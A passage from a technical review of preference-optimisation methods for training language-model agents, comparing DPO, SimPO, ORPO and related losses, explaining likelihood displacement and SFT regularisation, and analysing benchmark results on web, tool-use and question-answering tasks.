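SimPO trains the policy to make the winner more likely per token than the loser, whereas DPO only trains it to raise the winner's probability relative to the loser's, compared with the reference. In the example where the reference gives A a log-probability of −40 and D −35, a policy that gives them −39 and −36 has a positive DPO margin, although D is still 20 times as likely as A. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the winner had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

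SimPO's stricter requirement could be a disadvantage when the preferred trajectories come from an expert such as GPT-4. An agent usually assigns a higher probability to its own wording than to GPT-4's. SimPO would keep adjusting the agent until the expert's wording was more likely per token, even where both runs took equally good actions. DPO would measure only how much the relative likelihood of the two runs had changed from the reference model.

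SimPO has no reference model, and nothing else in its loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a low learning rate, varied training data and the model's own resistance to forgetting. They found that the policy stayed reasonably close to its starting point, but warn that in principle it could reach a low loss while its outputs got worse. A developer training an agent on a narrow set of tasks lacks the varied data that helps prevent this.

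ORPO, from *ORPO* (2024), uses an SFT term on the winner as its anchor. Let $p(y)$ be the exponential of the average log-probability per token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y_w) + \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the comparison. If the winner's tokens have a typical probability of 0.8 and the loser's 0.9, their odds are 4 and 9, and the comparison pushes to reverse that order. *ORPO* uses odds instead of probabilities because a ratio of probabilities pushed the loser down too hard in a model that was still learning the task. *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares several such losses, treats the SFT term as the regulariser. It ties the model to the winners, whereas DPO's reference represents the model's earlier behaviour.

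ORPO can combine SFT and preference training in one stage, but Meng and colleagues got better results by starting it from an SFT model. Their chat experiments on Mistral-7B also show what each part of SimPO contributes. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Loss | After their own SFT | From a released chat model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 |
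| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without the target margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Without length normalisation, SimPO did worse than DPO and produced long, repetitive text. SimPO's advantage therefore depends on more than removing the reference model. Hugging Face offers a version of DPO that keeps the reference model and normalises for length, which may be a better first choice for long agent runs.

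### A test on web agents

*When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2026) compares DPO and SimPO on a web agent that learns while in use. The agent, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, attempts each task once, in a fixed order. The tasks come from MiniWoB, which has short tasks such as filling in forms, and TimeWarp, which has longer ones. When the agent fails a task, GPT-4o tries it. If GPT-4o succeeds, its run becomes the preferred example and the agent's run the rejected one, and the agent trains on this pair before the next task.

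In the table, "trimmed" means that training used only three or four turns from each run, and that the system called GPT-4o for help only when it had solved similar tasks before. Compute is in quadrillions of operations.

| Training | MiniWoB, solved of 125 | Compute | TimeWarp, solved of 150 | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | – | 14 | – |
| SFT on GPT-4o's runs | 29 | 6.2 | 17 | 22.8 |
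| DPO | 37.5 | 16.7 | 41 | 60.3 |
| SimPO | 44.5 | 10.9 | 50 | 38.0 |
| DPO, trimmed | 40.5 | 8.5 | 39 | 20.4 |
| SimPO, trimmed | 40.5 | 5.9 | 46 | 19.9 |

On full runs, SimPO solved more tasks than DPO and used over a third less compute. Part of the saving comes from having no reference model, and part from needing fewer updates because the agent failed less often. On trimmed runs, SimPO still solved more tasks than DPO on TimeWarp, but not on MiniWoB.

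The comparison is weaker evidence about the value of a reference than it seems. Zhang and colleagues reset the reference to the current model before every update, so it never tied the agent to its original behaviour. Each update also made only one pass over a single new pair. If that amounted to one gradient step, the policy still equalled the reference when DPO computed its gradient, and the reference had no effect except to add computation. Both losses in this study averaged log-probabilities over turns, so their gradients would then have had the same direction and differed only in size. DPO's results also barely depended on $\beta$. On trimmed MiniWoB runs, the agent solved 39 to 42 tasks as $\beta$ varied from 0.05 to 0.5.

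The experiment shows that a small agent can learn from preference pairs without a reference model, at least over a few dozen updates. Long losing runs used much of the compute. On MiniWoB with DPO, trimming only the losing runs cut compute by 36%. Trimming only the winning runs cut it by 8%, because GPT-4o's successful runs averaged about three turns. Neither change altered the number of solved tasks by more than two.

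## Running the training and recognising its failures

Developers usually train the agent with SFT, let it attempt the tasks, and then run one or two rounds of DPO on the resulting pairs. The DPO loss can fall steadily while the agent gets worse, so they also have to watch several other quantities.

### Typical settings

*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a recipe similar to Song and colleagues' on a very different agent. Da and colleagues trained a software agent on pairs of attempts at the same bug, one that passes the tests and one that fails.

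| Setting | ETO, Llama-2-7B | Agent-RLVR, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data | Expert runs | A fifth of the successful runs |
| SFT learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Passes through the SFT data | 3 | 5 |
| DPO learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Passes through the pairs | 3 per round | 1 |
| Number of pairs | At most 1,938 per round (WebShop) | About 4,100 |

Both use a DPO learning rate that is a tenth of the SFT rate. SFT gradients shrink as the model comes to match the trajectories it is trained on. DPO has no natural end point when the preference labels never conflict, so the learning rate and the number of steps have to limit how much the model changes.

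ETO sets $\beta$ to 0.1 on WebShop and ScienceWorld and to 0.5 on ALFWorld. A smaller $\beta$ doesn't make the first updates much smaller, because at the start it scales every pair's gradient equally and the Adam optimiser rescales gradients. It has its effect later, when pairs start to carry less weight in the gradient.

Values of $\beta$ from different methods aren't comparable. Chen and Yuille use 0.008 in Agentic-DPO, which their length scaling reduces to 0.001 for an action of 64 tokens. The relative log-probability would then have to change by 1,000 to produce a margin of 1.0. In practice the pairs never lose much of their weight in the gradient, and the SFT term in the loss has to keep the model from drifting.

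### What to log

It's best to measure these on pairs and tasks that the developer has kept out of training:

- the log-probabilities of winners and losers, separately, compared with the reference;
- the margin, and the share of pairs in the right order;
- the length of new runs, in tokens and in turns;
- the share of actions that the environment can parse;
- the task success rate, overall and by type of task.

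Training libraries often report "chosen" and "rejected" rewards, which are $\beta$ times the log-ratios between the policy and the reference model. Both start at zero. A chosen reward below zero means that the winner has become less likely than under the reference model.

An average log-ratio can hide large drops for individual winners. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) plots a histogram of the log-ratios of all the winners. After one pass through the data, a significant portion had fallen severely.

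### Why SFT comes first

In Song and colleagues' WebShop test without expert runs, DPO alone made the untuned model worse. Filtered imitation followed by DPO gained 33.3 points, 30.5 of them from the imitation stage. With expert runs, imitation also produced most of the gain, as SFT added 45.2 points and ETO a further 4.3.

DPO needs pairs in which the winner is worth learning from, and an untrained agent seldom produces such a winner. *MolHop* (2026), on an agent that designs molecules with software tools, reports the share of attempts that followed the tool protocol before and after SFT. It rose from 21.8% to 91.1% for a 2-billion-parameter model, from 18.1% to 97.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 4.6% to 97.8% for a 9-billion-parameter model. The largest model started lowest, so a bigger model doesn't remove the need for SFT. At 4.6%, the chance of getting at least one valid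 run in four attempts at a task is only 17%.

In the extreme case, Agentic-DPO fell to 0% on StableToolBench without its SFT stage. All the model's candidate actions were unusable, so they provided no useful signal for the preference loss.

DPO is also better at suppressing outputs than at teaching new ones. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes earlier analyses in which DPO depended strongly on its SFT starting point and mainly lowered the probability of rejected outputs. One reason is that the loss uses logarithms, so cutting a rejected output's probability from 1% to 0.01% widens the margin as much as raising a preferred output's from 1% to 100%.

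A mismatched prompt can harm SFT too. Da and colleagues gave their agent hints on bugs it had failed to fix, and used the resulting successes as preferred trajectories in DPO. They left these runs out of SFT because including them made the model worse, probably by overfitting it to the prompt with the hints.

### How the winner can become less likely

Take run A, the correct purchase, as the winner and run D, which bought nothing, as the loser, with $\beta = 0.1$:

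| Run | Log-probability under the reference | After training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (winner) | −40 | −42 | −2 |
| D (loser) | −35 | −47 | −12 |

The margin is $0.1 \times (-2 + 12) = 1.0$, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.31. By these measures training is going well, but the agent is now 7.4 times less likely to produce A and about 163,000 times less likely to produce D. The probability removed from A and D has gone to other runs, which the loss doesn't measure.

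Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Nothing is lost if the agent now buys the right sneakers with slightly different wording, but the training has failed if it buys the wrong ones.

Their simplest experiment used one prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In every experiment of this kind, the preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21. Researchers had previously attributed such drops to long outputs, conflicting examples or limited model capacity, but the drops can occur without any of these.

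The cause is how a language model scores words. It turns the text so far into a vector $h$, and the score of word $z$ is the dot product of $h$ with that word's own vector $W_z$. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. Each word's score therefore changes in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}})$$

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.2, 0.5) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−0.2, −0.5). A step of size one along this difference lowers the score of "No" by 0.2 and that of "Never" by 0.49, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.2. If these are the only words and their probabilities start at 60%, 20% and 20%, then after three such steps the probabilities are 45%, 6% and 49%. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" is the most likely answer.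 This happens because the subtraction removed most of what the vectors for "No" and "Never" had in common, which was their negative meaning.

#### Which pairs cause it

For longer outputs, similarity also depends on the vectors $h$ at every token. Let $H_w$ be their sum over the winner and $H_l$ their sum over the loser. Razin and colleagues derive a score, which they call CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

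$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the winner's probability. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the data. In a test, a chat dataset was sorted by CHES and separate models were trained on groups of 512 pairs. Ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement, and in the lowest-scoring groups the winners became more likely.

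Pal and colleagues had offered a simpler explanation in *Smaug* (2024), that displacement comes from pairs whose texts differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues tested this in the same way and found that edit distance did not predict which groups showed displacement. Two texts can share few words and still have similar representations in the model.

The score also rises when the loser is longer than the winner, because the vectors in current models nearly always have positive dot products. If every such product were 1, a 200-token winner and a 2,000-token loser would score $200 \times 2{,}000 - 200^2 = 360{,}000$. If the lengths were swapped, the score would be −3.6 million. Failed agent runs are often longer than successful ones, so agent data may be especially prone to displacement.

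Step pairs are a risk too, because both actions follow the same history and may differ in only one argument. This similarity may have contributed to the collapse of ETO's step pairs, although nobody has measured CHES on them.

Filtering by CHES works well when data is plentiful. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own replies. In over 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals, and DPO on all the pairs cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results. An agent developer who started with 1,938 pairs would be left with 97 to 290, which is probably too few. It makes more sense to drop only the most similar pairs and also change the loss.

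### Displacement in agents

In *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed displacement while training a booking assistant. One of its components extracts details, such as an area or a price range, from the conversation. They used the mistakes this component made after SFT as losers, and the winners' reward dropped below zero. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the whole system provided everything the user had asked for.

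| Type of request | Before DPO on this component | DPO on its actual mistakes | DPO on balanced mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractions | 83.7 | 69.4 | 90.2 |
| Hotels | 76.7 | 73.1 | 83.6 |
| Restaurants | 85.3 | 73.3 | 89.7 |
| Taxis | 86.0 | 79.1 | 88.2 |
| Trains | 78.4 | 71.9 | 83.2 |

The mistakes were concentrated in a few categories, and Feng and colleagues believe that DPO taught the model to avoid those categories altogether. They therefore generated artificial mistakes for the other categories until the losers had the same mix of categories as the SFT data. The winners' reward then stayed positive. The new data may have helped in other ways too, but results from a second component, which identifies what the user wants to book, support the explanation. DPO on that component's actual mistakes hurt performance only on the three types of request that dominated the losers.

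A shopping agent could fail in the same way. If most of its losing runs page through search results, DPO may teach it never to open a second page.

The most detailed record of displacement in agents comes from online reinforcement learning. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine using GRPO, which standardises rewards within a task, as SWiFt does, and applies them to fresh runs. In their main example, the likelihood of correct runs stayed flat at first while the reward rose. The likelihood then fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120, with the reward still rising. After that, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the model collapsed.

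Correct steps inside failed runs were a large part of the cause. By step 140, about 60% of the runs with wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct run. Making the failed runs less likely also made these good searches less likely. DPO on whole runs has the same weakness.

Run length and the share of valid searches, two obvious places to look for warning signs, stayed almost constant until the collapse. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, rose slowly at first and then sharply. A developer training online should log entropy and the likelihood of successful runs, because the reward and the format checks can look healthy for a long time.

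Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when the likelihood of an action falls, and only to the tokens responsible. The penalty prevented the collapse and improved average results over plain GRPO by a relative 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter model. They didn't test it with DPO.

### Adding an SFT term

The most common remedy in DPO is to keep training on the winners with SFT at the same time:

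$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$$

Making A less likely now raises the second term, so the optimiser has a reason to widen the margin some other way. The SFT term also keeps the agent's actions in a valid format. Chen and Yuille removed it from Agentic-DPO on StableToolBench, with these results in per cent:

| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
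| SFT in several formats | 83.4 | 72.4 |
| Agentic-DPO without the SFT term | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Agentic-DPO with the SFT term | 90.9 | 76.5 |

The first row is essentially the starting point for the other two, so preference training lowered the score by about ten points without the SFT term and raised it by four to eight points with the term. Results also varied more between random seeds without the SFT term.

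Published values of $\lambda$ differ widely. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried values from 0.01 to 0.5 on chat data and got the best results at 0.03. Chen and Yuille use 0.5. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which trains an 8-billion-parameter model to judge other models' answers, uses 1.

Part of the difference may come from whether the code sums the SFT loss over tokens or averages it. At the start, DPO pushes up the winner's log-probability with a weight of $\beta/2$, or 0.05 for $\beta = 0.1$. A summed SFT loss with $\lambda = 0.5$ adds a weight of 0.5, ten times DPO's, so training is mostly SFT. If the code averages over a 200-token trajectory, the SFT weight is 0.0025, a twentieth of DPO's. The SFT weight stays constant while DPO's shrinks as the margin grows, so the balance shifts towards SFT during training. Working out this ratio is worthwhile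 before copying a $\lambda$ from another setup.

In Agentic-DPO, the SFT term is much stronger than the preference term. Chen and Yuille estimate that the preference term's initial push is an order of magnitude weaker. Some of the gain over the starting model may therefore come from the additional SFT.

The SFT term reinforces everything in the winner, including its mistakes. When B is the winner against D, the term trains the agent to buy sneakers in the wrong colour. With graded rewards, it is safer to apply the term only to winners above a threshold, as filtered imitation does. In the refusal experiment, the SFT term stopped the refusal rate from falling but raised it less than removing similar pairs did.

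An alternative is to keep the agent's actions close to the reference model's. *TCPO* (2025) does this for an agent in a simulated physical environment by penalising changes in the probabilities of action tokens. Success improved as the penalty weight rose to about 0.1 and declined at 1.

### Learning the format instead of the decision

An agent's action combines a decision with a way of writing it down. If the winner calls a tool in one syntax and the loser calls a different tool in another syntax, the model can lower the loss by learning the syntax alone. Chen and Yuille split the log-probability of an action into a part $G$ for the decision $u$ and a part $H$ for the format $\phi$. The relative log-probability of the two actions is then

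$$\big[G(u_w) - G(u_l)\big] + \big[H(\phi, u_w) - H(\phi, u_l)\big]$$

DPO increases the sum, whichever bracket the increase comes from. Writing both actions in the same format removes the most obvious differences, but the second bracket can still be large if, for instance, one tool has a more familiar name. Agentic-DPO therefore also varies the format each time a pair appears while keeping the preferred decision the same, so the effects of format should roughly cancel.

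Chen and Yuille also edit the history before some steps, inserting a wrong tool call, an error message and a remark that the agent will try something else. They leave the correct next action unchanged. This gives the agent some practice at recovering from mistakes, which expert runs seldom contain.

To test the effect, Chen and Yuille reworded the StableToolBench tasks in nine ways, such as renaming arguments, shortening tool descriptions and adding irrelevant tools. Trained without the rewriting, Qwen3.5-2B scored 88.0% on the original tasks and 76.6% on the reworded ones. Trained with it, the model scored 90.9% and 85.5%. A developer who tested only on the original tasks would have missed most of the improvement. The improvement also carried over to kinds of rewording absent from training, on which the model scored 86.9%.

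Showing several formats helps SFT even more, raising plain SFT from 57.1% to 83.4% on the original tasks. Preference training afterwards added much less. It is less clear how well this SFT model handles rewording, because the paper reports 81.1% in its main results but about 61% in its breakdown by type of change. Comparisons of DPO with SFT should use the same formats for both, because otherwise DPO will appear responsible for gains that SFT can also achieve.

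### Old runs and repeated rounds

Each round of DPO trains on pairs generated by the model before that round began. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a training step changes an output's log-probability in proportion to the gap between its true win rate and the win rate the model implies. Once the model ranks the old pairs correctly, it has little left to learn from them, and they don't include any new mistakes it makes. The natural response is to collect new runs and train again.

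Repeated rounds of ETO help only at first. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, performance improved for two rounds and declined in the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the second and third left the agent worse than after SFT. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, since each round uses the same tasks and expert runs, and add that ALFWorld's binary rewards make the problem worse. As the agent improves on the training tasks, it also fails fewer of them, so each round has fewer new pairs.

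Wrong labels can produce the same pattern. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model for three rounds. They ranked new replies with a reward model each round and then deliberately reversed some of the labels. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's reply to the SFT model's.

| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
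| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

With clean labels, the model improved each round, though by less each time. When 10% of the labels were reversed, it peaked in the second round. Each round used the previous model as its reference, so errors learned in one round carried over into the next. Fu and Xue instead used a weighted average of all earlier models as the reference, and the third round then reached 68.4% with 10% of labels reversed.

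On ALFWorld, a program determines success exactly, so label noise can't explain ETO's decline. Repeated tasks and drift from the moving reference are more likely causes. New tasks would help with the repetition, and a larger $\beta$ would help with the drift. Whatever the cause, a developer should keep the checkpoint from every round and choose among them by success on held-out tasks.

### Why fresh samples help

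Online DPO extends repeated rounds by training on outputs from the latest policy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compared it with ordinary offline DPO on summarisation. The offline version trained directly on human preferences. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same preferences, drew 25 summaries per post from the current policy, and paired the summary the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. Both versions used the same loss and hyperparameters.

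Online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same as the amount of preference data varied. This is puzzling because the online version had no additional human labels. Its reward model can only contain information from the original preferences, and Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions online and offline training lead to the same policy.

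Online DPO didn't take more training steps than offline DPO, so longer training doesn't explain its advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. Online training also improved on an offline DPO model when all the preference data came from a single policy, so the advantage doesn't depend on varied data.

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. The reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches only for policies that do well under that rule. Offline DPO has to learn the harder task of writing directly. Two further tests support this explanation. When the summaries were only two words long, and writing was about as easy as judging, online training gained at most about one point. It gained nothing when summaries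 were scored by word overlap with a human-written summary, which a reward model can't predict without knowing that summary.

Swamy and colleagues expect a larger gap on agent tasks but don't test this. The argument is plausible for shopping, since checking that the sneakers are waterproof and black and blue is much easier than finding them. There are also two reasons to collect fresh runs for agents that don't apply to summaries. First, the environment scores each new run, which adds information the old data didn't contain. Second, an agent can often go back a page after a mistake, so fresh runs can teach it to recover from its own mistakes.

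The drawback is the cost of running the agent. For most developers, one or two rounds of new runs are a reasonable compromise.

### Diagnosing a failed run

The table also includes problems with length, the reference model and variety from earlier sections.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The margin grows but winners become less likely | Winners and losers too similar, or losers of mostly one kind | Histogram of winner log-ratios; read new runs to see what replaced the winners | Add an SFT term, drop the most similar pairs |
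| Success falls on some types of task | Losers concentrated in those types | Share of losers by type of task | Balance the losers |
| The environment can't parse the actions | Too little SFT, or DPO steps too large | Share of valid actions before and during DPO | More SFT, a lower learning rate, an SFT term |
| Success falls when tools have new names | The model learned the format | Test with renamed tools and another syntax | Show each decision in several formats |
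| The loss falls quickly but success doesn't rise | Long losing runs dominate the loss | Plot the margin against the loser's length | Normalise for length, remove loops |
| The margin doesn't start at zero | Wrong reference model or outdated stored scores | Compute the margin before the first step | Recompute the scores with the SFT model |
| Entropy rises during online training | Successful runs are losing probability | Log their likelihood at every step | Penalise falls in likelihood, return to an earlier checkpoint |
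| A later round does worse than an earlier one | Repeated tasks, wrong labels or too much drift | Count the new pairs, recheck a sample of labels | Keep the earlier model, add tasks, raise β |
| Every success takes the same route | DPO has favoured one good action over others | Count distinct successful runs per task | Sample at a higher temperature, or use DDO |

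## Head-to-head results on agent tasks

Four studies compare DPO with supervised or reward-weighted fine-tuning on multi-step tasks, and their results conflict. DPO beat filtered imitation in the oldest study but did worse in two later ones. In the fourth, which has no filtered-imitation baseline, DPO on single actions did about as well as online reinforcement learning. In all four, the researchers' own method performed best overall, so it matters how carefully they set up the others.

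### ETO against filtered imitation and PPO

Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on expert runs, then continued training in three ways. Filtered imitation repeated SFT with the agent's own successful runs added to the expert runs. Online reinforcement learning used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The third method was ETO. The table gives average rewards out of 100. For "best of ten", the SFT agent gets no further training but makes ten attempts at each test task, and only the best one counts.

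| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT, best of ten | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Filtered imitation | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO has the highest score on all five tests, and with a single attempt it beats the SFT agent's best of ten. One WebShop example shows the kind of mistake it corrected. A customer wanted a hair-growth treatment in the option "3pc". The SFT agent bought the product without selecting the option and scored 0.5, while the ETO agent selected it before buying and scored 1.0. The SFT agent's mistake resembles run B in the sneaker example, where the agent chose the right product in the wrong colour.

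Some of ETO's leads look smaller when measured in completed tasks. On WebShop, ETO made a perfect purchase in 37.5% of 200 tests and filtered imitation did so in 34.5%, a difference of six purchases. On each ALFWorld test set, the difference is eight tasks out of about 140. The largest lead is on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, where ETO's average reward is 12.0 points higher than SFT's, but its success rate is only 4.7 points higher (78.2% against 73.5%). ScienceWorld can count a run as successful without a full score, so much of ETO's gain there came from completing more subgoals. Song and colleagues report one result per method and do not report the variation between training runs.

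ETO also improved on SFT with two other models. On unseen ScienceWorld tasks, it raised Llama-2-13B's score from 57.6 to 68.6 and Mistral-7B's from 52.2 to 62.5. On WebShop, the gains were 4.4 and 6.1 points, respectively. ETO's advantage over SFT is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model, though Song and colleagues didn't repeat the filtered-imitation baseline with these two.

Expert runs help explain why ETO did better than filtered imitation. When the agent fails a task, ETO can still learn from it by using the expert run as the winner in a preference pair. Filtered imitation learns nothing new from that task, because the agent has already trained on the expert run and has no successful run of its own. In the WebShop test without expert runs, filtered imitation did better than DPO.

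The PPO baseline is too weak to show much about online reinforcement learning. PPO training reduced the agent's success rate on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 60.0% to 22.1%. Song and colleagues attribute this to PPO's instability, made worse by binary rewards. But such a large drop probably means that PPO was set up badly, and the paper doesn't give its settings. Related algorithms did much better in later experiments, including on ALFWorld.

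### Reward weighting against DPO on question answering

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of reward weighting, reported in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (the later title of their paper on ReFit and SWiFt). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six sets of questions: ARC, OpenBookQA and SciQA (science), MMLU (57 academic subjects), CoSQL (database queries) and MathDial (school mathematics).

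In each conversation, the user asked a question, encouraged the model to think further, and then asked for a final answer. The model went through each conversation three times at different temperatures, and GPT-4o rated the results from 0 to 10. Every training method then used the same runs and ratings, which makes the comparison between them fairer.

The filtered-imitation baseline trained the model on the highest-rated runs. The DPO baseline compared only the final responses, and "step DPO" compared responses at each step, so neither tested DPO on whole runs. In thinking mode, the prompt asked the model to put its reasoning inside special tags. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

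| Questions | Untrained | Filtered imitation | DPO | Step DPO | ReFit | SWiFt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking mode** | | | | | | |
| ARC | 38 | 70 | 65 | 64 | 79 | 80 |
| MMLU | 28 | 60 | 64 | 64 | 71 | 70 |
| OpenBookQA | 36 | 65 | 62 | 61 | 65 | 68 |
| SciQA | 50 | 82 | 79 | 82 | 92 | 92 |
| CoSQL | 20 | 62 | 52 | 53 | 65 | 65 |
| MathDial | 0 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 9 | 19 |
| Average | 29 | 57 | 56 | 56 | 63 | 66 |
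| **Standard mode** | | | | | | |
| ARC | 57 | 80 | 64 | 63 | 77 | 78 |
| MMLU | 30 | 68 | 55 | 53 | 69 | 72 |
| OpenBookQA | 43 | 75 | 50 | 52 | 76 | 77 |
| SciQA | 65 | 90 | 76 | 75 | 95 | 95 |
| CoSQL | 13 | 61 | 28 | 29 | 63 | 66 |
| MathDial | 0 | 11 | 21 | 21 | 6 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 64 | 49 | 49 | 64 | 66 |

SWiFt has the best average in both modes. DPO scores about the same as filtered imitation in thinking mode and 15 points lower in standard mode.

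#### Does DPO lose because pairs discard reward information?

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that SFT and DPO do worse because they use the rewards only to select or pair runs, which discards information. Their results don't fit this explanation well.

Filtered imitation also discards the exact ratings, but in standard mode it averages 64%, the same as ReFit, which uses them. Losing the ratings may have mattered in thinking mode, where ReFit is six points ahead, but it can't explain DPO's 15-point deficit in standard mode.

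SWiFt also discards information when it standardises the ratings. If GPT-4o rates the three runs 6, 7 and 8, their weights are −1, 0 and 1. Ratings of 2, 5 and 8 give the same weights, although the gaps are three times as large. DPO on the best and worst of the three runs also starts with equal and opposite weights on those two and none on the middle one. With only three runs per question, SWiFt and DPO can therefore begin with nearly the same information.

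GPT-4o also gave DPO's conversations a lower average rating than the untrained model's in all twelve comparisons. On ARC in thinking mode, the untrained model scored 6.47, DPO 5.72 and SWiFt 7.19. This looks more like a training failure than a result of discarding information, which should make a method learn less but shouldn't leave the model worse than before on the score used to rank its training pairs.

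The use of thinking tags also points to a problem with DPO. On ARC, the untrained model used them in 75.1% of cases, SWiFt in 97.9% and DPO in only 8.7%. Step DPO, which trained on every step, fell to 8.0%, so training on final responses alone probably wasn't the cause. Losing the tags doesn't seem to have caused the low accuracy. A distilled version of filtered imitation used them in only 21.7% of SciQA conversations and still answered 90% correctly, compared with 82% for the ordinary version. DPO's deficit was also larger in standard mode, which doesn't ask for tags.

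The training settings are a more likely cause. The paper's appendix lists a learning rate of 0.00003 and four passes through the data for ReFit and SWiFt, although the paper's description of the algorithm specifies only one pass. The appendix also lists settings for distillation, but it gives no learning rate or $\beta$ for DPO and mentions no SFT stage before DPO. If DPO used the same learning rate as ReFit, that rate was 30 times ETO's. A fair test would need a DPO baseline with its own settings, ideally one that starts from the filtered-imitation model.

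#### How much the accuracy scores mean

Part of the improvement over the untrained model comes from learning to give an answer that the scoring program recognises. MathDial and CoSQL questions offer four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The untrained model scored 0% on MathDial and 13% to 20% on CoSQL, so it must often have failed to give a recognisable answer. No method reached 25% on MathDial, so the two MathDial rows provide almost no information about mathematical ability.

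GPT-4o's ratings were also unreliable. In one example from the appendix, it gave the untrained model 8 out of 10 for accuracy while noting that the model hadn't yet stated its final answer. In another, SWiFt's model worked out the correct answer, D, but GPT-4o criticised it for answering A. SWiFt raised the average rating in most comparisons but lowered it on MMLU, CoSQL and MathDial in thinking mode. On MMLU and CoSQL, accuracy more than doubled even though the rating fell.

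The sizes of the test sets are also unclear. The paper describes 100 test questions per set, but its standard errors imply between 120 and 300 conversations. Perhaps the tests included up to three runs per question, in which case the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than reported. The ten-point lead over filtered imitation on ARC in thinking mode is nearly three reported standard errors, so it would probably still be distinguishable from chance, but differences of two or three points would not be.

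These conversations also differ greatly from most agent tasks. The user follows a script, so the model's replies don't affect what the user says next, and with only three steps, early mistakes have little chance to cause later ones. One small test used longer conversations on OpenBookQA. ReFit answered 93% correctly with eight steps and 87% with ten, while SWiFt answered 80% and 60%. Each figure comes from only about 15 conversations, and the test didn't include DPO. Still, it suggests that SWiFt's lead over ReFit may not carry over to long runs, where SWiFt also gives negative weights to every sensible step of a below-average run.

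### Agentic-DPO against online reinforcement learning

Chen and Yuille compared more types of training than the other studies, using Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. They included DFT, which is Wu and colleagues' reweighted form of SFT, and GRPO as the online reinforcement learning method. DFT's weights come from the model's own token probabilities, not from reward, so this study doesn't test reward-weighted fine-tuning.

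The table gives the percentage of retail cases solved on τ-bench, averaged over three random seeds. "SFT on rewritten data" uses the same varied formats and edited histories as Agentic-DPO.

| Training | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| SFT | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
| SFT on rewritten data | 22.1 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
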